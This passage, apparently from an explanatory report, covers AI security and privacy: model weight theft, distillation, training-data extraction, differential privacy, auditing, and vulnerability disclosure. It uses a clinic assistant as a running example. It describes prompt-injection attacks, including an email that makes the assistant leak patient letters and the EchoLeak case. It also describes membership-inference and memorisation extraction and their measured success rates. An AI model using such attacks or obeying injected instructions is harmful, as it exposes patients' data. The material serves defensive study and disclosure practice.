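RAND's example of a third-level attacker is a team of about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. Its example of a fifth-level attacker is a team of about a thousand experts with several years and up to $1 billion.

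The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that AI companies don't publicly state their levels on this scale. He or she estimates that most are between finishing SL2 and properly reaching SL3, and that a few of the most advanced may have begun on SL4. This is one specialist's undated estimate, but it suggests that a determined state could steal the weights of most leading models.

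Companies describe their security in their own terms, which makes it hard to compare. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. This is close to SL3, except that it leaves out part of the insider threat. The encryption and access restrictions that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra could fit several levels.

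As one of its security measures, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them and might trigger an alarm. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take almost 12 days.

This works less well for the clinic. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in under four and a half hours at the same speed. If the clinic had fine-tuned a small adapter of 20 million parameters and left the original weights alone, everything the model had learned from the letters would be in a 40-megabyte file, which a thief could copy in 40 seconds. The original model is public and needs no protection from theft, but the clinic should guard the adapter as carefully as the letters.

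### Theft and distillation

A competitor can imitate a model without copying its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The new model has different weights but behaves somewhat like the original. The competitor doesn't need to break into any system, and each request can look like one from an ordinary customer.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese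 models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A risk assessment should split "model theft" into two entries, distillation and theft of the weights, because they require different controls and cause different harms. Encrypting the weights and vetting staff would not stop distillation, which uses only the answers the model gives to customers. Usage limits for each customer, identity checks on new accounts and software that detects suspicious patterns of questions could help, but a distiller can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Distillation mostly threatens the developer's business. Theft of the weights also threatens anyone whose data the model has memorised, and removes the developer's control over how people use the model.

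### Whether the controls are worth the trouble

Two security incidents that affected AI companies in 2025 involved much more ordinary failures. In January the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken control of the whole database. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

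In November an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for software developers, and copied a file with customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. The attacker did not get conversations, passwords or keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

A password would have protected DeepSeek's database. In the Mixpanel case, the damage depended on how much data OpenAI had sent to a supplier, not on OpenAI's own defences. Neither incident had anything to do with how language models work. Both support the case for basic controls, but two cases that became public can't show how common such failures are.

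Critics of security requirements make three main complaints, and the one about delay is partly right. Separate training environments and new tests after each update take time, and a company that does this work may lose customers to one that doesn't. But finding a problem late also causes delays. The clinic would spend longer retraining a model to remove a group of letters than leaving them out at the start.

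Small developers have a stronger complaint. To meet ETSI's requirements in full, the clinic would need security training for its staff, a threat model, an inventory, an audit trail, a published policy for reporting flaws, and tested plans for incidents and recovery. A large laboratory has departments for this, while the clinic may have one part-time technician. NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges, and ETSI lets operators consider a control's cost when deciding how to treat a risk. But being told that controls should be proportionate doesn't much help a technician decide which ones to skip.

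The third complaint is that such rules produce paperwork. Many of NIST's suggested actions begin with establishing a policy or documenting something, and an organisation can do either without becoming any safer. DeepSeek could have had a good policy on database access and still left that database open. Documentation is useful only when someone will use it for a particular job, such as checking an inventory to find which systems use a library that turns out to have a flaw.

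I have found no controlled study of whether these controls reduce incidents in AI systems.

The evidence comes from ordinary software, and some of it is encouraging. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began writing most new code in languages that prevent such errors. This result supports changing the design, the central idea of security-first development, more than it supports documentation.

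The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme for small organisations certifies five basic technical controls, including secure settings, prompt updates and restricted access. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are probably more likely to join, so not all of the difference is due to the scheme. Even so, a short list of technical controls looks like a better start for the clinic than ETSI's full set. The clinic could use a safe file format, check the hash, put the adapter and logs behind a password, limit replies and delete the training copy of the letters within a day or two.

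### Outside audits of security practice

A reader of a system card can't check a company's statement that it encrypts its weights, and the company has good reason to withhold details that would help a thief. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine this confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as accountants do with a company's finances.

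The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, harmful social effects and information security, including the theft of models and user data. Auditors would examine the whole company, because testing one model can't show who has access to the weights or what happens on internal systems. For example, no test of DeepSeek's models would have revealed that the company had left a database open.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The second requires more access to confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

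A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so the paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement and research into other ways to pay auditors. It also suggests a body to supervise them. An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its systems, so the paper says an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. It warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Outsiders' access to secrets also creates another way to steal them, so the paper proposes that some auditors see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises.

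Audits are most justified for weight security at the largest laboratories, where a failure could affect many people and outsiders can't tell from public documents whether the protection is good. An auditor could check whether a company had reached SL3 and report the level without revealing how the company reached it. For uploaders on Hugging Face, an audit would cost far more than most of their models are worth. Instead of a full audit, the clinic could pay an independent tester for a few days to send hostile emails, look for exposed files and try to copy the adapter.

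## Privacy-first development

Even if the tester extracted no data from the clinic, its patients never agreed to have their letters used to train a language model. Security controls keep outsiders away from data, but they don't limit what the organisation holding the data does with it. Privacy-first development sets those limits at the first design decision by specifying which personal data a system may use, for what purpose and for how long, and how much the finished model may reveal about any one person.

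A developer can protect privacy at five stages: choosing what data to collect, cleaning it, training on it, correcting the finished model, and running the model for users. Protection at the early stages is usually stronger, because nobody can extract data from a model that was never trained on it.

### Collecting less and cleaning the rest

The clinic may not need patients' letters to get replies that sound like its own. A few dozen invented letters, or a page of style instructions in the prompt, might be enough. The clinic could try both in an afternoon before using its archive.

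If it still needed real letters, it could use software to replace names, phone numbers and dates of birth. Such software misses details that identify someone only in combination. If a letter mentioned "the village vet with the rare blood disease", most of the village would know who it was, even without a name.

Deduplication, or removing repeated text, also limits memorisation. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured the effect of repetition in fine-tuning in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They added 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers) to the training data of four small models, repeating each between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output.

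Google's Gemma 2 2B reproduced 46.9% of the secrets it had trained on five times and 88.1% of those it had trained on ten times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none at ten copies but 61.7% at 50 copies, so a developer can't rely on a safe number of repetitions found for somebody else's model. In a separate run, Noor and colleagues used the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition, and Gemma 2 2B reproduced none of them after one copy and 90% after ten.

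Deduplication software also wouldn't catch the details that recur in one patient's letters, because letters with different dates and complaints aren't duplicates. The clinic would have to strip out those details separately.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Filtering and deduplication reduce the risk by an amount that nobody can state in advance. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on it. Suppose the clinic could train its model twice, once on a dataset D that includes a certain letter and once on D′, which is identical except that the letter is missing. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could lead to many different models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

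Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the letter can change the probability of any result, and larger values allow more influence. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If ε were zero, the letter could make no difference beyond that allowance. Abadi and colleagues prefer δ to be less than one divided by the number of records, which for the clinic's 50,000 letters means less than 0.00002.

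The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a letter was in the training data. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker guess "yes". The left-hand probability is then the true-positive rate (TPR), the chance of a "yes" when the letter was there. The right-hand probability is the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance of a "yes" when it wasn't. So

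TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can identify at most about 7.4% of the training letters, plus a negligible δ. Chen and colleagues' attack on ordinary fine-tuned models identified 14.6% at the same false-positive rate. For an attacker with letters about 1,000 people, half of them in the training data, the expected number of correct identifications would fall from 73 to at most 37.

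*That which we call private* (2019) states this limit for any test of whether a record was in the training data, including tests nobody has invented yet. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, knows exactly how the model was trained and may control the rest of the training data. Sending the model more prompts doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it applies to the weights and anything an attacker computes from them.

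But the limit loosens quickly as ε grows. With 1% false positives, it is 55% when ε is 4. When ε is 5, the formula gives 148%, which is above 100% and therefore rules out nothing. Users learn very little from a developer who advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε.

### Clipping and noise

Abadi and colleagues achieve the guarantee with DP-SGD, a method that changes how training adjusts the weights. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight so that the model predicts a piece of text better. DP-SGD limits how much any one piece of text can contribute to these changes and adds random noise to obscure its contribution.

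1. The software picks a random batch of letters and calculates a separate gradient for each.
2. It clips the gradients. If a gradient's overall length exceeds a limit C, the software scales it down to C. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise in proportion to C.
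4. It divides the total by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

An unusual letter tends to have a large gradient because the model predicts it badly. Clipping stops even this letter from moving the total by more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

Each step still reveals a little, so a program called a privacy accountant adds up the total over training. Better accounting can prove a stronger guarantee for the same training. In one example with 10,000 steps, an older theorem gave an ε of about 9.34 and Abadi and colleagues' method gave about 1.26.

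Noor and colleagues tested whether clipping alone would be enough. For Llama 3.2 1B, clipping cut extraction at 20 copies from 94.7% to 38.7%, but at 50 copies the model reproduced every secret. For Gemma 3 1B, extraction at 50 copies was higher with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%). When they also added noise, with an ε of 5, the four models reproduced none of the secrets in 9,600 tests.

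That result is much better than the guarantee requires, since an ε of 5 rules out very little. The guarantee covers the worst case, while Noor and colleagues tried two fairly simple ways of querying a model. An attacker with better prompts or more attempts might recover something.

Programming mistakes can also invalidate the guarantee. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations that affected the promised protection. Testers can use the attack formula to catch such errors. If a developer claims an ε of 2 and an attack reliably identifies 20% of records with 1% false positives, the claim must be wrong. NIST issued guidelines in 2025 to help organisations judge such claims by software vendors.

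### A patient with fifty letters

The guarantee also depends on what D′ leaves out. If D′ leaves out one letter, the protected unit is a letter. A patient with one letter in the archive gets the full protection, but a patient with fifty gets much less, because all fifty affect the model.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang et al., 2024) gives the simple rule for this. If one record has protection ε, a group of *k* records has protection *k*ε. Suppose the clinic trained with an ε of 2 per letter. For a patient with two letters, ε would be 4, and an attacker with 1% false positives could identify up to 55% of such patients. For three letters, the formula gives more than 100%. For fifty letters, ε would be 100, and the guarantee would be worthless. More careful calculations give somewhat better values, but patients with long illnesses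 still get the weakest protection.

The clinic could make the patient the protected unit instead. It could use at most five letters from each patient, for example, and add enough noise to hide all five. Or it could average the gradients of each patient's letters before clipping, so that a patient with fifty letters can't influence the model more than a patient with one.

Either method makes the model worse. Chua and colleagues tried the first on the Enron emails, using up to ten emails per sender. The median sender had written two, and one had written 5,049. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts new text, rose from 19.5 without differential privacy to 28.5 with an ε of 8 and 35.2 with an ε of 1. On a set of book summaries, with the book as the protected unit, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.3, even at the strictest setting.

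The guarantee in the Enron test protected senders but not the people they wrote about. The clinic would have a similar problem if it grouped letters by the patient named at the top. A letter to a daughter may describe her mother's dementia, and the mother would be protected only if someone noticed that the letter also belonged in her group.

### VaultGemma

Differentially private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), calls it the largest open-weight model trained this way. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

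The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text. One sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Google included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. By the simple rule, seven copies have an ε of 14, which offers almost no formal protection. In a blog post about the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They add that making each person the protected unit would be better wherever a developer can tell whose data is whose.

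Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, even when it counted near-copies. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The table gives percentage scores and includes GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
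|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues estimate the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of it comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from privacy. The gap is largest in general knowledge, as expected, because the method limits what a model can learn from any single passage.

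The clinic would gain little by fine-tuning VaultGemma without differential privacy. When Noor and colleagues did this, the model reproduced 45.8% of the secrets they had repeated 50 times. The clinic would need to use differential privacy in its own fine-tuning, but its archive of 50,000 letters is small for that. Google added noise once to each batch of about 518,000 sequences, so each sequence's share of the noise was tiny.

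A model trained with differential privacy may also invent more. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and asked it to write about their subjects. For recent AI products, an automated checker found 37.7% of the claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at the strictest setting it had apparently learned nothing useful about these products. It wrote false claims in place of the missing facts. In the better articles, human raters found support in the source for 54% of claims without differential privacy and 32% with an ε of 16.

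This matters less if the clinic needs the letters only for their tone, which thousands of them share. The assistant could then look up each patient's facts in that patient's own correspondence. But other skills may decline too. In Noor and colleagues' tests, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

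Google has since gone further with fine-tuning than with training from scratch. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for this work, reports that it has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. Google Research's index of posts on *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* listed no successor to VaultGemma as of 5 October 2026.

### Removing data from a finished model

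A patient may ask the clinic to remove their letters from a model after training. The reliable method is to retrain without them, which is affordable for a small adapter but extremely expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights, for example by training the model to make the unwanted text less probable.

It is hard to show that unlearning worked, because failing to extract information from a model doesn't prove that the information is gone. In 2024, American researchers found that storing "unlearned" models at lower precision, a common way to save memory, brought much of the text back. The models retained about 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at lower precision. Google Research was still publishing new ways to audit unlearning in June 2026. Even perfect unlearning wouldn't change copies of a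 model that other people had already downloaded.

Output filters, which are cheaper, compare each answer with a list of protected text and block any match. But a filter for exact copies misses slightly altered ones, and researchers led by Daphne Ippolito showed in 2022 that users can deliberately get altered copies, for instance by asking for the text in capital letters. A filter also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who copies them can run the model without it.

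The clinic should still check outgoing emails for other patients' names and dates of birth, which would catch many accidental disclosures for very little work. But the check can't show that the model has forgotten a patient's details, or that it never memorised them.

### Hiding requests from the operator

People also reveal personal data when they use a model. If the clinic rented a more capable model from a cloud company, it would have to send patients' emails to that company's computers. Encryption protects the emails on the way, but ordinary servers decrypt them before the model processes them, so the company's staff could read them.

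Confidential computing uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory and isolate it from the machine's administrators. The processor also signs a statement of what software it is running. The user's device checks this statement and sends data only if the software is an approved version.

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a service based on similar principles. Its servers are meant to delete each request after answering it, and Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and Meta has built one for AI features in WhatsApp. These systems protect users' data with technical barriers that outsiders can at least partly check, instead of relying on a company's promise not to look at it.

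Attackers with physical access can still sometimes defeat the hardware, as researchers showed in October 2025 when they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000. The size and timing of encrypted traffic can also reveal information. Microsoft researchers reported in November 2025 that an eavesdropper could often use them to recognise the topic of a chatbot conversation.

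Confidential computing doesn't control what the model does with the data, either. A stranger's email could still make the assistant send out another patient's letter, and the hardware would protect that process from interference like any other. O'Brien and colleagues also found confidential computing important but too difficult for a small research programme.

### Conversations as training data

Most chatbot users don't have this protection. In 2025, Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to use customers' chats to train models by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

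Until that August, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. It then began asking users whether to allow training, with permission already switched on in the form. The company keeps chats for up to five years if users agree and normally for 30 days after deletion if they don't. Business customers have different contracts, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2025 that they did not train on those customers' data by default.

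Developers have a reasonable case for training on users' chats, which show where a model fails with real people better than invented tests do. The people who supply the data are also among those who benefit from the improvements. But many users never change a default setting, and those who opt out later can't withdraw text from a model that has already been trained on it. The person with the most to lose may not be a user. If a receptionist pasted a patient's letter into a personal chatbot account to shorten it, whether the letter became training data would depend on the receptionist's settings.

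### When the law treats a model as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including rights to see it and, in many cases, to have it deleted. Those rights would apply to a model only if the model itself contained personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and told regulators to decide case by case.

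For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

The test fits the technical evidence fairly well. It covers extraction that succeeds only some of the time, so a developer can't rely on one failed attempt. An output filter protects against extraction through queries but not from the weights. Differential privacy with the patient as the protected unit would be much better evidence. But the board asks for the likelihood to be "insignificant" without setting a number, so a developer can't look up the ε it needs.

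The opinion also covers models that somebody trained unlawfully.

- If the model still contains personal data and the same organisation uses it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- If another organisation uses such a model, regulators should ask whether it made appropriate checks first, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
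- If the developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it, the original breach should not affect its later use.

The second case applies to the clinic, which downloaded its model. A model card with no information about personal data would make the checks difficult.

Developers also need a legal basis for training. Many rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The EDPB asks whether the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, whether the developer could pursue it less intrusively, and whether people's rights outweigh it. The last question depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. A patient writing to a doctor probably doesn't expect to help train a language model. Health data also has extra protection under the GDPR, so the clinic would need more than a legitimate interest.

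In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that the company had a legitimate interest in doing so. That September the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the people concerned. A developer might use that reasoning to argue that its model's weights are anonymous when another organisation holds them, but the argument would be weak if the model could produce a letter with a patient's name in it.

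EU data protection law may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states' governments agreed on a position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments presented as simplification in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says a new article would expressly allow organisations to process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments also want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The proposal would therefore not by itself put models outside the law.

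Critics think people would lose too much under the plan. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb calls it "digital expropriation", and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes it as more AI training and less data protection. The plan is not yet law. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

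Privacy specialists generally want companies to delete conversations quickly, while security teams want to keep them long enough to find misuse, and both have good reasons.

Security teams often can't recognise an attack from one request. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent separately, and investigators had to connect them. Distillation spread over thousands of accounts is also hard to recognise from a single request. A company that deleted every request immediately would find such campaigns much harder to detect, and couldn't identify the victims afterwards.

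But stored conversations can also reach people the users never meant to see them. DeepSeek left more than a million log entries open to the internet. In May 2025 a court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve even chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force until September. A company that keeps logs to detect misuse may also be tempted to use them for training or advertising. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and they may stop asking if they think someone will read their questions.

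A common compromise is to scan conversations automatically and keep only the suspicious ones for longer. This reduces the amount stored, but most of what remains may still be innocent. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches all of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of a billion conversations, it would flag 10,000 malicious ones and about a million innocent ones. Staff would have to read about 100 innocent people's private conversations for each malicious one they found.

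Differential privacy can help companies learn how people use chatbots overall, and Google Research published a method for doing this in December 2025. A company could use the resulting statistics to see that questions about a certain drug had doubled, but not to find one criminal, because differential privacy is designed to prevent any one person from standing out.

The case for keeping logs is therefore strongest when the model is powerful enough to do serious harm and the company bars training on the logs and deletes them on a fixed date. Customers can't check that the deletions happen, but an auditor of the kind *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes could. Apple's approach of keeping nothing seems better for a service that only summarises messages on a phone, where misuse can do less damage.

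Even the clinic's minimal log of opened letters and recipients needs a deletion date, which should depend on how quickly the clinic is likely to notice a leak. If the clinic deletes the log after 30 days and a patient complains after 60, it will know something went wrong but not which other patients were affected.

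## Sharing information about flaws, attacks and incidents

Suppose the clinic finds in its log that a stranger's email made the assistant send out twelve patients' letters. The clinic can warn those patients, but sharing what it found could also help others. The uploader could warn everyone who downloaded the model, another clinic could search its inbox for the same wording, and a regulator could learn that such attacks are happening. Rao and colleagues' advice to share security information could mean any of these three kinds of sharing, which need different rules.

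- Disclosing a flaw means telling whoever can fix it. The uploader would need the exact email, the model's version and its settings, but not the patients' names.
- Exchanging threat intelligence means telling other likely targets what attackers are doing. Another clinic would want the wording of the email the same day, even if nobody yet understood why it worked.
- Reporting an incident means telling an authority that something has gone wrong, often because a law requires it. A regulator would want to know how many patients the leak affected, and might not need the email at all.

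Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days may be sensible while the developer fixes it, if only one researcher knows about it. That would be a poor rule for an attack already under way, because every other clinic would remain exposed.

### Disclosure, CVE identifiers and ISACs

Someone who finds a flaw in a program has to decide whom to tell and when. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes two main approaches. With full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, so attackers may learn of the flaw before anyone can fix it. With coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay, commonly 90 days. The delay gives the developer time to write a fix, and the planned publication discourages the developer from ignoring the report. Aim Security took this second approach with EchoLeak. It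 told Microsoft privately, and both companies published details after the fix.

Everyone involved also needs a common name for the flaw. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that began in 1999, gives each flaw an identifier, such as EchoLeak's CVE-2025-32711. A supplier's notice, a news report and a hospital's scanning program can then all use the same identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score, and a related list, CWE, describes the types of weakness behind such flaws. If the clinic keeps an inventory of its software, a technician can compare it with new CVE entries in a few minutes.

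The CVE catalogue relies on voluntary, unpaid submissions, as Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Gap*, a position paper on reporting attacks on AI. It also depends on American public money, which nearly ran out in April 2025.

Many industries share threat intelligence through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes ISACs as central hubs for the owners and operators of infrastructure such as water, finance and healthcare. A hospital that receives a new kind of malicious email can send the details to its ISAC, whose staff compare them with other reports and alert the other members. The ISAC can leave out the hospital's name, so the hospital doesn't have to tell its competitors it was attacked.

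Some quantitative evidence suggests that disclosure gets flaws fixed. Researchers led by Ashish Arora reported in 2010 that publicly disclosing a flaw made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google's Project Zero team finds flaws in many companies' products and normally gives the companies 90 days to respond. It reported in 2022 that fixes had taken an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Project Zero had no comparison group, so its deadline may not be the only reason for the improvement.

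Publishing a flaw also helps attackers. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș found in 2012 that attacks using a flaw could increase by as much as 100,000 times after the flaw became public. Publication is still worthwhile when a patch exists and people install it, because most of the extra attacks then fail. The case for publishing is much weaker when there is no patch.

The benefit of ISACs is harder to measure. An attack that fails because of a warning leaves little trace, and organisations that join an ISAC probably take security more seriously than those that don't.

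### Flaws without a patch or an owner

Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Their reasons, and some from Hall and colleagues, show where each part of the existing system fails.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the developer can remove the flaw before the finder publishes it. Nobody can do this for prompt injection, because an attacker can reword an email that a developer has trained a model to resist. When the 90-day disclosure period ends, the finder has to publish an attack that may still work or keep quiet indefinitely. Operators can at least use that period to limit the damage, for example by restricting which letters an assistant can search. Even a much better version of an open-weight model protects only the people who hear about it and download it.

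It is also unclear whom to tell. At least four parties could be responsible for the attack on the clinic: the company that trained the original model, the uploader, the maker of the program that connects the model to the inbox, and the clinic itself. Finding the right one may be impossible. Bieringer and colleagues point out that a model's weakness can come from its training data, reused weights or code, often with no proof of which.

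Memorised text makes this worse. Hall and colleagues ask whether someone who discovers it should tell the model's developer, the data's owner or the people the data describes. Their interests may conflict. A patient might want the clinic to switch the assistant off immediately, while the uploader would prefer to investigate quietly first.

Many unrelated language models also share the same weakness, so an attack that works on one often works on others, as Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed. Ordinary programs can share a flaw when they use the same code library, but correcting the library fixes them all. Language models from different companies have no such common part to replace. Someone who finds a flaw and tells only one company therefore leaves the others unprepared, and publishing the flaw when that company is ready may expose the others' users.

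Readers would learn almost nothing from a catalogue entry that lists a model as open to prompt injection, because nearly every model is. A single severity score would not help much either, because severity depends on how the model is used. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red with green, which is far more serious in a self-driving car than in a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

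Finally, the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next. Suppose an attack email succeeds 2% of the time and the uploader tries it 20 times. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that every attempt will fail, and the uploader may then close the report as a mistake. The uploader would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work.

The same problem arises after a fix. If 150 new attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. A useful report must therefore state how many times the finder tried the attack and how often it worked, and a developer who claims a fix should give the same two numbers.

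The ordinary disclosure system works for some AI flaws, so "doomed to fail" is too strong. Coordinated disclosure and CVE worked well for EchoLeak, a prompt injection, because a single company ran the product and could change the software around the model. They also work for flaws in the programs that train and run models. Bieringer and colleagues themselves mention a CVE entry for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. The difficult cases are weaknesses in the model whose effects no single company can limit for everyone.

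### Two proposals for reporting AI flaws

Bieringer and colleagues want reports to show which weaknesses attackers actually use, since lists of possible weaknesses already exist. In June 2025, they compared nine databases of AI incidents and flaws. Five relied on public information such as news stories and research papers, three accepted direct submissions, and only one used anonymous reports. Most also covered matters other than attacks on AI. The OECD's common format for AI incidents has 29 fields, none of which concerns the attacker or the weakness exploited.

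One proposal is for companies to collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, called "disclosure datasets", instead of negotiating separately over every malicious prompt. Each developer could then test and train its next model on everybody's examples. This would spread the work and give developers time to add protections before a batch became public. It would do little for a clinic facing an attack this week, so it can't replace quick exchanges of threat intelligence.

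A company may be unwilling to share a model or its data because they are trade secrets, even though others need some way to check its report. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that the company identify the underlying cause of the problem and demonstrate it on a public model with different data. If a particular string of characters made the clinic's assistant recite a patient's letter, the clinic could fine-tune a public model on invented letters, show that the same string made it recite one, and publish that result. Other developers could then test their own models without seeing any patient's details. The method fails if the string was not the real cause, and Bieringer and colleagues admit that finding the cause may be impossible.

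They would have an independent body collect reports, check that each demonstration faithfully reproduces the original problem, and release sensitive details only in aggregate. They reject insurers for this role and are wary of relying on one government, given CVE's funding scare. Reports would have to be machine-readable because there could be so many, and they would have to include exact version numbers and an inventory of the system's components. Reports about agents would have to be longer still, because an attack may depend on which tools an agent has and which other agents it works with.

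Bieringer and colleagues want reporting to be easy, but they also want more information than CVE collects, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. They suggest reusing model cards to save work. This would help only if the cards contained the information, and most of the cards that Rao and colleagues found had no risk section.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), deals more with the people who find flaws. It recommends that researchers use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct, and that developers run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, with a legal safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith. It also recommends that the industry build a way to send one report to every developer and operator the flaw may affect.

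The safe harbour matters because some companies' terms of service forbid the work needed to find flaws. Hall and colleagues report that AI developers have targeted researchers for their work, and that some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers faced similar treatment for decades before companies began offering bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws.

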